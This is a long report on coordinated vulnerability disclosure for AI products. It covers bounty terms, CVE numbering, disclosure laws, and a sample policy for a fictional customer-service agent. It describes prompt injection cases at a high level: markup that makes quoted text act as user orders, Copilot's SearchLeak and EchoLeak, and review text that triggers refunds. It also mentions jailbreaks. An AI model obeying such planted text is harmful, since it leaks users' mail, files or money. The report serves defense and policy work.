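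Suppose the consultant reports the contract leak on March 1 and DocuQuery stops replying to her on March 20. She can publish on May 30 if the program sets a 90-day deadline, but if it requires consent, she has to wait until somebody replies. Publishing on May 30 could put customers at risk, since attackers might read about an unfixed leak, but DocuQuery can remove that risk by switching off the feature. It has much less reason to act quickly under a consent rule.

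A 90-day default would suit DocuQuery. Finders could publish earlier once the fix is live, and DocuQuery could extend the deadline once if it gives a reason. It doesn't need the extra weeks that makers of downloadable software often want for users to install a patch, because it updates its own servers. If DocuQuery closes a report as harmless, it should let the finder publish at once, because a vendor that sees no danger in a flaw has little reason to keep it secret.

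### Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms

In its public bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish the vulnerabilities they discover and asks only that they coordinate the timing. But the next sentence bars finders from revealing even the existence of a vulnerability to anyone else until they have written confirmation from Anthropic. The company sets no deadline for sending it and doesn't explain whether it would be confirming the flaw, the fix or permission to publish. Anthropic also tells finders to follow HackerOne's disclosure guidelines, but its own policy in effect requires them to get the company's consent before disclosure.

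Anthropic promises never to restrict reports about similar vulnerabilities in other organizations' services. This helps when several companies' services share a weakness, though a finder may struggle to explain the attack to another vendor without revealing that it also works on Claude.

The invitation-only jailbreak programs are much more restrictive. Participants in Anthropic's biology program may tell people that the program exists and that they take part in it. They need permission to disclose any jailbreak, even a resolved one, or details of the test questions, models or safeguards. Anthropic may publish the data they submit, with no time limit.

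OpenAI (2026) turned its biology program into a permanent one in July and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Accepted applicants still sign an NDA. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* described the NDA as covering all prompts, completions, findings and communications. The July announcement doesn't repeat these terms or indicate that OpenAI relaxed them.

| Program | May the finder publish after a fix? | May she tell another affected vendor? |
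|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public security bounty | Yes, at a time coordinated with Anthropic | Yes |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak program | Yes, at a time coordinated with Anthropic | Yes |
| Anthropic's biology program | Only with Anthropic's express consent | Apparently only with consent |
| OpenAI's biology program | No, under the April terms | Unclear |

### Dangerous outputs and indefinite silence

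Publishing a biology jailbreak gives anyone a working prompt until the company blocks it, and the answers it produced remain dangerous even after the block. The company also has good reason to keep its test questions from attackers.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept the need for secrecy before a fix but object that these nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) never expire. Governments and the public can't learn how often safeguards fail or how quickly companies repair them. If a jailbreak reported to one company also works on other companies' models, those companies may never hear about it. NDAs may also drive finders away. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". A Hacker News commenter whose interests matched OpenAI's biology program called its NDA "a lot to ask". These remarks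 don't show how many skilled people stay away, but someone who refuses to sign can still post a jailbreak on social media.

Much of the disagreement disappears when harmful outputs, prompts and basic facts about a jailbreak have separate rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that NDAs continue to cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but let researchers describe their work at a high level after a fix or a reasonable waiting period. They also want exceptions that let researchers tell governments and other affected AI companies.

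Such a summary could say only that in May the finder got a model to answer four of five restricted biology questions, and that the company blocked her method 19 days after her report. This would show policymakers how badly the safeguard failed and how long the repair took, while revealing almost nothing to attackers. If she added that the method relied on a particular kind of role-play, an attacker could start trying variations, some of which might still work on this model or another.

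The company should have perhaps ten working days to check a finder's summary for dangerous details, but it should not be able to block the summary because it is embarrassing. The waiting period matters as much as the review, because if finders could publish only after a fix, a company could keep them all silent by never fixing anything.

### One model, three products

Suppose a model provider sells three companies access to the same model. DocuQuery uses it in its mail agent, another company in a coding assistant, and a hotel chain in a booking chatbot. A finder testing DocuQuery's agent discovers that a certain pattern of markup makes the model treat quoted text as an order from the user. An attacker could use this to make DocuQuery's agent forward mail and the coding assistant run commands on a developer's computer. The hotel's chatbot can only write text, so the worst a guest would see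 is a strange reply.

Amazon recently fixed a comparable flaw in Kiro Web, its hosted coding tool. According to a vulnerability record republished by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center, planted content could run commands in a subscriber's development environment when the agent repeated it. The problem arose with specific third-party models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. Because the record lists these models, other companies that run them can check whether they have the same problem.

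| Company | What it can change | Does the finder know it is involved? |
|---|---|---|
| DocuQuery | Require approval before the agent writes to a new address | Yes, she found the flaw there |
| Maker of the coding assistant | Run the agent's commands in an isolated environment | No |
| Hotel chain | Very little, but it also has little harm to prevent | No |
| Model provider | Filter out the markup or retrain the model | Only if DocuQuery names it |

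The finder can identify only one of the four companies. The model provider is probably the only one that knows who else uses the model, so nobody will warn the maker of the coding assistant unless DocuQuery forwards the report to the provider. DocuQuery should send the markup, the model version and settings, the number of attempts and successes, and the date the finder hopes to publish. It should leave out customers' mail, and the finder's name unless she agrees to share it.

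DocuQuery should also tell the finder which model and version it uses, so she can contact the provider herself. If its contract with the provider forbids this, DocuQuery should tell her so and pass messages between her and the provider. Naming the model helps attackers a little, but it lets the finder continue if DocuQuery loses interest.

The repairs will finish at different times. DocuQuery might add its approval step in two days, while the coding company might need three weeks to isolate its agent's commands, and retraining the model could take months. If DocuQuery published on the third day, it would show attackers how to break into developers' computers. If everyone waited for the retrained model, users would not hear about the problem until months after both products were protected. The best time to publish is probably after about three weeks, when both dangerous products have their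 own protection, and no later than the 90-day deadline. But the companies may not know about each other, so somebody has to coordinate the date.

### CERT/CC as coordinator

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has arranged publication dates for flaws in ordinary software since 1988. It accepts reports, contacts the affected vendors, helps them agree on a period of secrecy and publishes an advisory once they have fixes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend this model for AI because under it no single vendor can suppress a finding indefinitely. CERT/CC has already handled AI cases, including two jailbreaks it reported in 2025 that worked on most leading chatbots.

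A finder should consider contacting CERT/CC when a flaw affects several vendors or when a vendor stops replying. In the markup example, CERT/CC could ask the model provider to warn its other customers, but couldn't force it to cooperate. Without the provider's help, CERT/CC might not discover the coding assistant either.

### FLARE-AI: one report for several recipients

FLARE-AI, the open-source tool that sends flaw reports into CERT/CC's process, is meant to save finders from reporting the same flaw several times. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues describe the tool and the research behind it in their 2026 ICML paper, *FLARE-AI*. They compared 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security agencies, incident databases and others. Between June and August 2025, they consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC.

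The shortest form, OpenAI's on the Bugcrowd platform, had seven fields, and the longest, for the US nonprofit MITRE's database of attacks on AI, had 53. The difference in effort is smaller than these totals suggest, because OpenAI required four of its fields and MITRE only 15. Most forms asked for the model's name but had no separate fields for its version or how the finder accessed it. A developer may need both, since people can use Claude, for example, through its website, the API or another company's product.

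Only three of the 12 systems let finders stay anonymous: CERT/CC's, the AI Incident Database's and Anthropic's form on HackerOne. Anthropic has since replaced that form, so the count may be out of date. Recipients and coordinators said they need to know whether a finder has published or is about to, but only CERT/CC and Google asked finders about this.

In FLARE-AI, the finder starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the tool stops the submission and directs her to the proper authorities, since even possessing the evidence can be illegal. Otherwise, her answers determine which questions come next. She must complete six fields and can complete up to 30.

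The tool then produces a report that other software can read. She can download it and send it herself, or have the tool send it to recipients she chooses from dozens of developers, agencies, coordinators and databases. If she tags a model as affected, the tool suggests its developer and other suitable recipients. It sends the report by email or through a direct connection to the recipient's system, and can convert it to other formats, such as the one CERT/CC uses. The design gives developers the full technical details but gives incident databases only public information.

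One FLARE-AI submission could report the markup flaw to both the model provider and CERT/CC, without the finder filling in several forms. But this works only if she knows which model DocuQuery uses. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the flaws that spread through dependencies between AI products, so DocuQuery still has to name its supplier.

Nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI leads to more reports, faster triage or better coordination, and Longpre and colleagues list all three as questions for later research. In their early tests, security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had already found, which exposed unclear terms and missing answer options. These tests are useful evidence about the form, but they don't show whether companies act on the reports. Several organizations have committed to receiving reports. A better test would compare repair times when finders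 use FLARE-AI and when they contact each company separately.

### What the vendor should publish

After a fix, the vendor should publish an advisory, a short public notice that describes the flaw, who was affected and what customers need to do. DocuQuery's advisory on the contract leak could read:

> From February 3 to March 9, the DocuQuery assistant could quote files from other customers' shared folders because its search index skipped a permission check. We fixed the index on March 9, and you don't need to install anything. We have written to every customer whose files the assistant exposed. If you received a letter, we recommend changing any passwords in the listed files. We thank the consultant who reported this leak, which is identified as CVE-1900-0417.

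The identifier comes from the public catalog of the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program. This one is fictional, since the program reserves the prefix CVE-1900 for examples. Without an identifier, a customer's security team may not know whether two news stories about a leak in an AI assistant concern the same flaw.

CVE Numbering Authorities assign the numbers, and many large vendors are authorities for their own products. DocuQuery isn't one, so it could ask MITRE for a number, since MITRE typically assigns them when a supplier has no authority of its own. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require vendors that are authorities to publish their advisories where people can read them without logging in. DocuQuery should do the same, especially if parts of its trust center require registration.

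The advisory is also the natural place to credit the finder, because the rules for CVE records keep names out of the description. The record does have an optional field for credits. DocuQuery should ask the finder how she wants to be credited. OpenAI credits finders by name, alias or affiliation if they request it. In an unpaid program, credit may be the finder's only reward, and she may need it to show clients what she can do.

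### Hosted AI services and prompt injection

Under the current CVE Program rules, in force since August 25, 2026, an authority that assigns CVE numbers may not refuse one solely because a product runs in the cloud or uses AI. This covers hosted AI services, even though their customers have no patch to install. The authority should publish a vulnerability and assign it a number if it could cause significant harm, or if other people need to act or assess their risk. A tag marks records for products that exist only as hosted services.

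The rules don't mention prompt injection by name. Their definition of a vulnerability requires a weakness in a product that an attacker can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of something. Getting past an inherently imperfect detection technique generally doesn't count by itself. A message that only gets past DocuQuery's injection filter probably wouldn't get a number, but one that makes the agent forward a customer's mail should. Most jailbreaks probably wouldn't qualify, since they bypass imperfect safeguards without breaking into anything.

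The October minutes of the CVE Board (2025) mention a draft playbook on when AI flaws, including prompt injection, should get CVE numbers. The working group that wrote it emphasized that most issues arise in applications, not models. NVIDIA similarly argues that numbers should generally go to applications and frameworks, because bias, memorized data and susceptibility to hostile inputs are statistical properties of models. NVIDIA's position fits how vendors repair most of these flaws, but the company also develops models and so benefits if other companies' applications get the numbers.

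The rules also suggest how to number the markup flaw. If a company can use another product's functions securely, each product that uses them insecurely gets its own number. DocuQuery and the coding assistant would each get one, since an approval step or an isolated environment would have prevented the harm. The hotel's chatbot wouldn't need one, because a strange reply has no security effect. If no secure way to use the model existed, a single number would cover the flaw.

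Microsoft has treated flaws in Copilot, a single hosted product, in different ways. The OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) records that SearchLeak, a prompt injection flaw discovered by the security company Varonis, received the number CVE-2026-42824 in June 2026. An attacker could hide instructions in a link to Copilot's search page and steal emails, access codes and files after a single click. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot SearchLeak Vulnerability That Could Expose Emails and Files*. A year earlier, Microsoft also gave a CVE number to EchoLeak, another Copilot injection flaw that it fixed on its servers (TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent*).

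In August 2025, Microsoft fixed a flaw that could leave gaps in Copilot's audit log, which companies use to check who has opened their files. Microsoft didn't assign the flaw a CVE number or notify customers. The finder's account, Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log*, says Microsoft told him it wouldn't issue a number because it had rated the flaw "important", not "critical". Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion* also reports the rating and the lack of notice.

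The flaw's severity was a poor reason not to publish it. The repair protected future logs but couldn't restore missing entries, so a company that had relied on its log to investigate a leak needed to know that the log might be incomplete. Under the current CVE test, customers' need to assess their risk would be enough to recommend publication. DocuQuery should apply that test to every confirmed flaw, even when it can repair the flaw without its customers' help.

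OpenAI generally doesn't reserve numbers for flaws on its servers and concentrates on flaws in software it distributes, including those that require users to act. If a flaw is already public and the responsible authority refuses a number or fails to answer within 72 hours, the finder can turn to the organization that oversees that authority, which must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If one does, another authority assigns the number.

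Since August, authorities must also let people request a number without accepting terms that would prevent its publication. Authorities that don't will lose their right to decide first. A vendor that is an authority therefore can't keep this right if its only reporting route is a bounty with an NDA. But the change does little for participants in the biology programs, since most of their jailbreaks probably wouldn't qualify for a number.

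### Flaws that a vendor's AI finds elsewhere

AI companies now also use their models to look for vulnerabilities in other people's software. They need a separate policy for this, because whoever finds a vulnerability mainly has to decide whom to tell and how long to wait before publishing. A reader who confuses this policy with the one for vulnerabilities in the company's own products could easily get the wrong deadline.

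Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets target deadlines for sharing details of the flaws Anthropic reports. For flaws reported from January 1, 2027, the target is 30 days if they are critical or high-severity and 45 days otherwise, or when a patch is out, if that comes sooner. The deadline for earlier reports is 90 days. If attackers are using a flaw, the target shortens to seven days, and maintainers who are making progress can get extensions.

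Suppose Anthropic reports a critical flaw on January 4. If the maintainer hasn't replied by January 19, 15 days later, Anthropic aims to involve an outside coordinator. If there is still no patch on February 3, it aims to share the details. If the maintainer instead releases a patch on January 24, Anthropic would generally wait until February 23 to publish the full technical details, so that users have time to install it.

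Anthropic gives other companies a deadline but sets none for itself when outsiders report flaws in its products. The difference is partly justified, since its policy for the reports it sends promises human review and, where possible, a suggested fix. But a deadline also protects users from a slow vendor, and that reason applies equally to Anthropic. Short deadlines could also be hard on volunteer maintainers, many of whom already receive more AI-assisted reports than they can handle. Anthropic plans to agree with a project on a manageable pace before sending it large numbers of findings.

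OpenAI has no fixed publication deadline. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) usually allows publication only with the maintainer's consent, with exceptions such as active attacks or a maintainer who doesn't respond. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI added a proposal in October 2026 for critical flaws that affect many products at once. Maintainers and researchers would first confirm the flaw and test a fix, then give selected distributors and security companies early notice, involve governments, notify more parties, and help users after the patch. Maintainers would decide who learns early. OpenAI is still asking for advice on how to weigh wide early notice against the risk of a leak.

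The CVE program recently gave OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to assign CVE numbers to flaws that their models discover in certain software (Cybersecurity Dive). The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires human validation and notice to the supplier before publication. If the supplier isn't a numbering authority, the AI company can assign a number after 72 hours, provided no other authority has done so. The pilot runs for six months before a formal review.

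DocuQuery doesn't search for vulnerabilities in other companies' software, but its agent might come across an exposed password on a supplier's website while working for a customer. DocuQuery would then be the finder, and its staff should check the discovery and report it under the supplier's policy. They shouldn't let the agent decide by itself whom to tell.

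## What do laws and standards already require?

Vendors choose most of the terms of their disclosure programs, but several laws and standards already require some parts. The broadest is the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), which will require makers of software and connected devices to have a coordinated disclosure policy from December 2027. Its rules on reporting attacks already apply. The others cover consumer devices, US government agencies, or companies that choose to follow them. Nearly all of them concern security, and none would require DocuQuery to accept a report that its assistant invented a payment deadline.

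### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The act, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software that connects to a device or network. Most duties fall on the manufacturer, the company that markets the product under its own name, even if the product is free. The law firm Lewis Silkin points out that companies outside Europe have the same duties if they put the product on the EU market.

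From December 11, 2027, a manufacturer must have a coordinated disclosure policy, enforce it, and provide a contact address for reports. The product's instructions must tell users where to report vulnerabilities and find the policy. The contact point can't consist only of automated tools, so an AI company that handles all its support through a chatbot would have to add something like an email address or a form.

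The act leaves the contents of the policy largely open. Its recitals, the introductory notes that help courts interpret the articles, describe a structured process that lets the manufacturer fix a vulnerability before the details become public. They also suggest publishing security policies in a machine-readable format and allow bug bounties. But the act doesn't require a list of systems open to testing, a safe harbor or a deadline for answering the finder. The recitals encourage governments to protect finders from liability, which leaves that protection to national law.

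Manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities "without delay" during a support period of at least five years, or the product's expected life if that is shorter. After releasing a fix, they must publish a description of the vulnerability, its severity, the affected product and what users should do. In justified cases, they may delay publication until users have had a chance to install the fix. The act gives the finder no matching right to publish, so a consent rule like Anthropic's would probably satisfy it.

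Products already on the market before December 11, 2027 are exempt from these duties unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them after that date. AI products change often, so this exemption may not last long for them. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission's interpretation is that an update can count as a substantial modification if it adds risks that the original assessment didn't foresee, for example through new interfaces that outsiders can reach. If DocuQuery gave an old desktop app an agent that reads incoming mail, the update would probably qualify.

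### Reporting attacks within 24 hours

The reporting duties took effect on September 11, 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*). They cover actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, such as an attacker inserting malicious code into a product's update channel. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the online reporting platform, which was live by September 14 (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). The manufacturer files each report once, and the platform normally delivers it to both ENISA and a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT).

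| Stage | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available | Within one month after the fuller notification |

Suppose DocuQuery sells a desktop app. At 10 a.m. on Monday, January 11, 2027, its engineers establish that a criminal has used planted text to make the app's agent forward a customer's mail. The early warning is due by 10 a.m. on Tuesday and the fuller notification by 10 a.m. on Thursday. If a filter that limits the attack is ready on January 20, the final report is due by February 3. DocuQuery must also inform the affected users, and the CSIRT may inform them if DocuQuery takes too long.

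A finder's report doesn't normally start the 24-hour period. The manufacturer must first have reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited the vulnerability without the system owner's permission, and the recitals exclude vulnerabilities discovered through good-faith testing. DocuQuery would therefore have to report the consultant's contract leak only if it learned that somebody else had exploited the leak maliciously.

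But a finder may also be the first to notice an attack, and DocuQuery's ten working days for assessing reports would then be far too long. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the Commission interprets "becoming aware" in line with the EU's rules on personal data breaches. Under those rules, a company becomes aware once it is reasonably certain of a breach, and it may investigate briefly first. Leaving the report unread for a week would be hard to defend as a brief investigation. DocuQuery's form should ask whether the finder has seen signs of an attack, and staff should check any report of such signs the same day, including weekends.

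The reporting duties apply to products sold before December 2027 and continue after support ends. Manufacturers don't have to report exploitation they knew about before September 11, 2026. Authorities can't fine small companies for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they can fine them for missing the deadlines at later stages.

When a vulnerability is in another company's component, the manufacturer has to report it only if someone has exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. From December 2027, the manufacturer must also tell the component's maintainer about any vulnerability it identifies in the component, exploited or not, and share any fix it develops. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the manufacturer should use the maintainer's disclosure channel if there is one, and needn't report a vulnerability the maintainer already knows about.

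### AI products that run only online

Many AI products fall outside the act because customers use them only through a browser. The Commission issued guidance on which products the act covers on July 27, 2026, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on November 17 (InfoEUROPA's *Orientaciones sobre la aplicación del Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia*, 2026). The guidance isn't binding, but the law firm Lewis Silkin expects national authorities to follow it.

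Under the guidance, software the user installs is a product with digital elements, but software that runs remotely and that the user only accesses is not in itself one. The act also covers "remote data processing" that such a product needs for one of its functions, provided the manufacturer designed the remote software or is responsible for it. The table applies these rules to some common AI products, and its last two rows are inferences from the definitions.

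| How customers get the AI product | Does the act cover it? |
|---|---|
| Assistant that works only in a browser | No, unless it supports the functions of a covered product |
| Phone app, desktop app or browser extension | Yes, with the manufacturer's server functions that it needs |
| Smart home assistant | Yes, and it may face a stricter conformity check |
| Model reached only through an API | Probably not as a product in its own right |
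| Model weights sold for download | Unclear, because the act defines software as "computer code" |

If the consultant in the original Hartmann case used DocuQuery's assistant in a browser, the act would not cover the missing permission check. If DocuQuery also sold a phone app that relied on the same search index, the index would count as remote data processing for the app, and the act would cover the vulnerability. This is an odd result for customers, who could lose the same files either way.

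DocuQuery's model provider designed its hosted model independently, so the model probably isn't part of DocuQuery's product under the act, even if the phone app can't answer questions without it. In its security assessment, DocuQuery would still have to consider the risks of depending on the model.

The manufacturer rules generally don't cover free open-source software, including many agent frameworks and tool connectors, unless the supplier makes money from it. Orrick says that charging only for support doesn't normally change this, but requiring users' personal data for unrelated purposes can. Organizations that systematically support open-source projects meant for commercial use have lighter duties. They must report attacks and incidents to the extent that they take part in development, according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026).

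Another EU law, NIS 2, requires many cloud providers to manage cybersecurity risks, including through vulnerability handling and disclosure, but it generally applies only to medium-sized and larger providers. A company with 30 employees, modest revenue and a browser-only AI assistant could therefore fall outside both laws.

### Which AI flaws the act covers

The act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. A prompt injection, which the act doesn't mention, fits this definition if it makes an installed agent send private mail to a stranger. A payment deadline that the product invents doesn't fit, because it can occur without an attack. Jailbreaks are less certain. The act's security requirements concern data, functions and networks, so they probably don't cover a jailbreak that only produces dangerous text.

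From December 2027, manufacturers must release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities where their risk assessment shows that this requirement applies. This will be awkward for makers of agents, which sometimes follow planted instructions. However, a vulnerability is defined as exploitable only if an attacker could use it effectively under practical conditions. DocuQuery could therefore argue that its agent meets the requirement because customers must approve every new recipient. An agent that can send mail anywhere without approval would be much harder to defend.

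The European Union also links the CRA to its AI Act, which regulates AI systems by risk. A high-risk AI system that meets the CRA's requirements can also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, if the manufacturer demonstrates this in its declaration of conformity. The AI Act's separate requirements on accuracy and robustness still apply. Orrick thinks the Commission may issue more guidance on how the two laws apply together.

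### UK rules for devices and AI systems

Since April 29, 2024, the UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure regime has applied to makers of internet-connected consumer products, such as phones, smart speakers and cameras. It generally excludes laptops and desktop computers. Manufacturers must publish at least one contact for reporting security issues and state when people who report issues will receive an acknowledgment and further updates. This information must be available in English, free of charge and without a request for personal details, so putting it behind a trust center's registration form would not comply.

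This is one of the few binding rules that require private companies to state response times. But it sets no maximum, so a manufacturer could promise an acknowledgment within 60 days. It also doesn't require a safe harbor, a list of permitted tests or terms for publication. The duty covers a device's associated software, so it probably covers a security flaw in the assistant on a smart speaker. It doesn't cover rude or invented answers, or DocuQuery's browser service.

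In January 2025 the UK government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, which applies to AI systems whether they run on a device or online. Under the code, developers and the organizations that operate AI systems should publish a clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure policy. Both DocuQuery and its model provider could follow the code. The European standards body ETSI used it as the basis for a technical specification, TS 104 223, and later for a European standard, EN 304 223. Both documents keep the disclosure policy requirement.

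The code and the standard treat threats such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection as security problems, and they describe AI attacks much more specifically than the CRA does. They don't cover bias or ordinary mistakes. They let the company decide what its policy says, so a short page with an address and a few testing rules might be enough.

### The US directive for federal agencies

Binding Operational Directive 20-01 goes much further, but it applies to US civilian federal agencies, not the companies that sell to them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued it in September 2020 and gave agencies 180 days to publish a disclosure policy. Each policy had to state which systems were in scope, which tests were allowed and where to send reports, and it had to permit anonymous reports. Agencies could start with a single system but had to include all their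 internet-accessible systems within two years.

An agency must treat research as authorized if it concludes that the finder made a good-faith effort to follow the policy, and must commit not to recommend or pursue legal action over that research. It must tell finders when to expect an acknowledgment. It can ask them to delay publication for a reasonable, limited time, but can't otherwise restrict publication. Agencies must also set internal target times for handling reports. CISA recommended no more than three business days to acknowledge a report, seven days to assess it and 90 days to resolve it.

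The directive applies to vulnerabilities in an agency's systems regardless of the technology. A report that an agency's public chatbot revealed another citizen's file would belong in the agency's program, but a report that it gave the wrong office hours would not. Although the directive doesn't bind private vendors, it is a useful model for them because it shows that a government could require authorization, scope and limits on secrecy together across many organizations. A small vendor could copy its structure with little effort.

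### The EU code for general-purpose AI

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is the main exception to the focus on security. Companies sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for providers of the most advanced models, which could pose "systemic risks" including help with chemical or biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. A universal jailbreak for biology could therefore matter under the code even if nobody breaks into a server, but a model inventing a contract date would not.

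Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators free access to their models after release, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. They also agree not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing or publishing their findings. None of the other instruments here prohibits technical retaliation, such as closing an evaluator's account.

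To be protected, evaluators must not intentionally disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's published disclosure procedure, which can't normally delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings. A company can ask for longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the systemic risk.

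Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the code, so the nondisclosure agreements in their biology programs seem hard to reconcile with the 30-day limit. But bounty participants may not count as independent evaluators under the code, and the exception would probably cover a working prompt or a weapon recipe. The exception is a weaker reason for withholding a high-level summary.

The code also offers little protection to a stranger who finds a flaw by accident. Companies publish criteria for choosing evaluators, and the promise covers people testing in that role. The consultant has never applied to a model provider for access, so she would have to rely on the provider's ordinary safe harbor, if there is one.

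### ISO/IEC 29147 and 30111

Two international standards cover disclosure programs. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving vulnerability reports and publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers how the vendor's staff handle a report between those two steps. Both apply to vendors of any kind of software or hardware and are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The UK's device rules let manufacturers meet the vulnerability-reporting requirement by following certain parts of ISO/IEC 29147.

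In the Hartmann case, DocuQuery would follow ISO/IEC 29147 when it received and acknowledged the consultant's report. Under ISO/IEC 30111, an engineer would then reproduce the leak, trace it to the search index, judge its severity, fix the permission check and test the fix. Staff would also look for the same mistake elsewhere in the product. DocuQuery would follow ISO/IEC 29147 again when it told the consultant the result and published the advisory.

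A vendor that adopts only the first standard may answer politely while reports wait for an engineer, and one that adopts only the second may repair vulnerabilities quickly but never hear about those that outsiders find. SpaceXAI's safety mailbox provided at least part of what the first standard covers, but Barton-Cooper saw no sign of what the second covers.

The 2018 edition of ISO/IEC 29147 requires a vendor's policy to state only how the vendor prefers to receive reports. It recommends that the policy also describe its scope, what communication finders can expect and how the vendor publishes vulnerabilities, but makes legal terms and a disclosure timeline optional. A company can therefore claim to follow the standard without offering safe harbor. Both standards concern security vulnerabilities, so a vendor that wants to handle other AI flaws would have to extend the process.

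### What no instrument requires

The table compares what each instrument requires of a disclosure policy. "No" means that the instrument does not require the element, not that it forbids it.

| Instrument | Contact | Scope | Safe harbor | Response times | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, from December 2027 | Yes | No | No | No deadline for answering finders | Vendor must publish fixed vulnerabilities |
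| UK device rules | Yes | No | No | Vendor must state them, but chooses the length | No |
| UK AI code and ETSI standard (voluntary) | Policy required, contents open | No | No | No | No |
| BOD 20-01 (US agencies only) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Agency must say when to expect an acknowledgment | Agency may ask only for a limited delay |
| EU general-purpose AI code (signatories only) | Published disclosure procedure | Systemic risks of advanced models | Yes, for outside evaluators | No | Normally no more than 30 business days' delay |
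| ISO/IEC 29147 (voluntary) | Yes | Recommended | Optional | Recommended | Recommended, with an optional timeline |

None of these laws and standards requires a private vendor to protect every good-faith finder from legal action, answer finders within a set time, or provide a channel for reporting everyday AI flaws such as invented answers. The binding rules on disclosure policies require a vendor like DocuQuery to have only a contact address, a policy with few prescribed contents, and notices about fixed vulnerabilities. Whether even those rules apply depends on whether customers install something.

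The European Union expressly lets organizations set stricter security requirements than the CRA's for the products they buy. A bank choosing an AI assistant could require a safe harbor and a ten-day triage deadline in its contract, which would give DocuQuery a commercial reason to offer both.

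## What would a complete policy for an AI product look like?

A complete policy can fit on two or three pages. The draft below is for Tamber, an invented company of 60 people that sells a customer-service agent to online shops. A shopper writes to the agent in a shop's chat window, and the agent can look up her order, read her customer record and issue a refund. The agent runs on Osprey 3, a model from Larkfield, which is also invented. An attacker could use the agent to steal money as well as data, and the people most likely to notice a fault are shoppers who have no contract with Tamber.

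### The draft

> **Purpose.** Tamber makes an agent that answers shoppers' questions and issues refunds for online shops. We want to know about ways people could misuse it, and about cases where it harms someone even though nobody attacked it. Anyone, including shoppers, may report a problem. We don't pay for reports, but we'll credit you if you'd like.

The draft invites shoppers because they are often the only people who see what the agent wrote.

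> **What you may test.** You may test our dashboard at app.tamber.example, our API at api.tamber.example, and the agent in a test shop we set up for you. Larkfield allows tests of its model through the test shop. Don't test live shops, their payment companies, Larkfield's website and API, or our staff. If you find a flaw in any of these by accident, stop and tell us anyway.

Live shops are off limits because they belong to Tamber's customers, who haven't agreed to let strangers attack them.

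> We accept reports of flaws that let someone see data that isn't theirs, such as another shopper's address, or get money that isn't theirs, for example by persuading the agent to refund an order they never paid for. We also accept reports that the agent did something nobody authorized, such as cancelling other people's orders because of text in a product review. Please also report it if the agent reveals a secret, such as an access key from its instructions, or writes something harmful, such as an insult to a shopper. We don't need reports of odd replies that harm nobody, such as a poem about parcels.

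The list goes by effect, so a finder doesn't have to work out whether her trick counts as prompt injection or a jailbreak.

> **Test accounts and limits.** Ask for a test shop at tamber.example/security, and we'll open one within 2 working days. Its shoppers, orders and money are fake, so you may plant text anywhere, lie to the agent and try to get refunds. You may send 100 messages a day, by script if you like. If you see a real person's data, stop, keep no copy and tell us. If you test with an AI tool, you're responsible for what it does.

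Play money lets a finder prove a refund flaw completely without taking anything from a shop.

> **What to send.** We need a description of what happened and what you expected, the date and time, and the conversation ID from the chat menu. If you have no ID, copy the whole conversation, including the messages before the problem. It also helps to know the model version and settings shown in the test shop ("unknown" is fine), how many times you tried, how many attempts worked, and whether each began in a new conversation. Other useful details are any text or file you planted and where you put it, any sign that someone has already used the flaw, whom else you've told, and when you hope to publish. You may stay anonymous. Never send us sexual material involving children, real or generated. Report it to the police or a child-protection hotline, and give us only the conversation ID. Black out any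 instructions for weapons.

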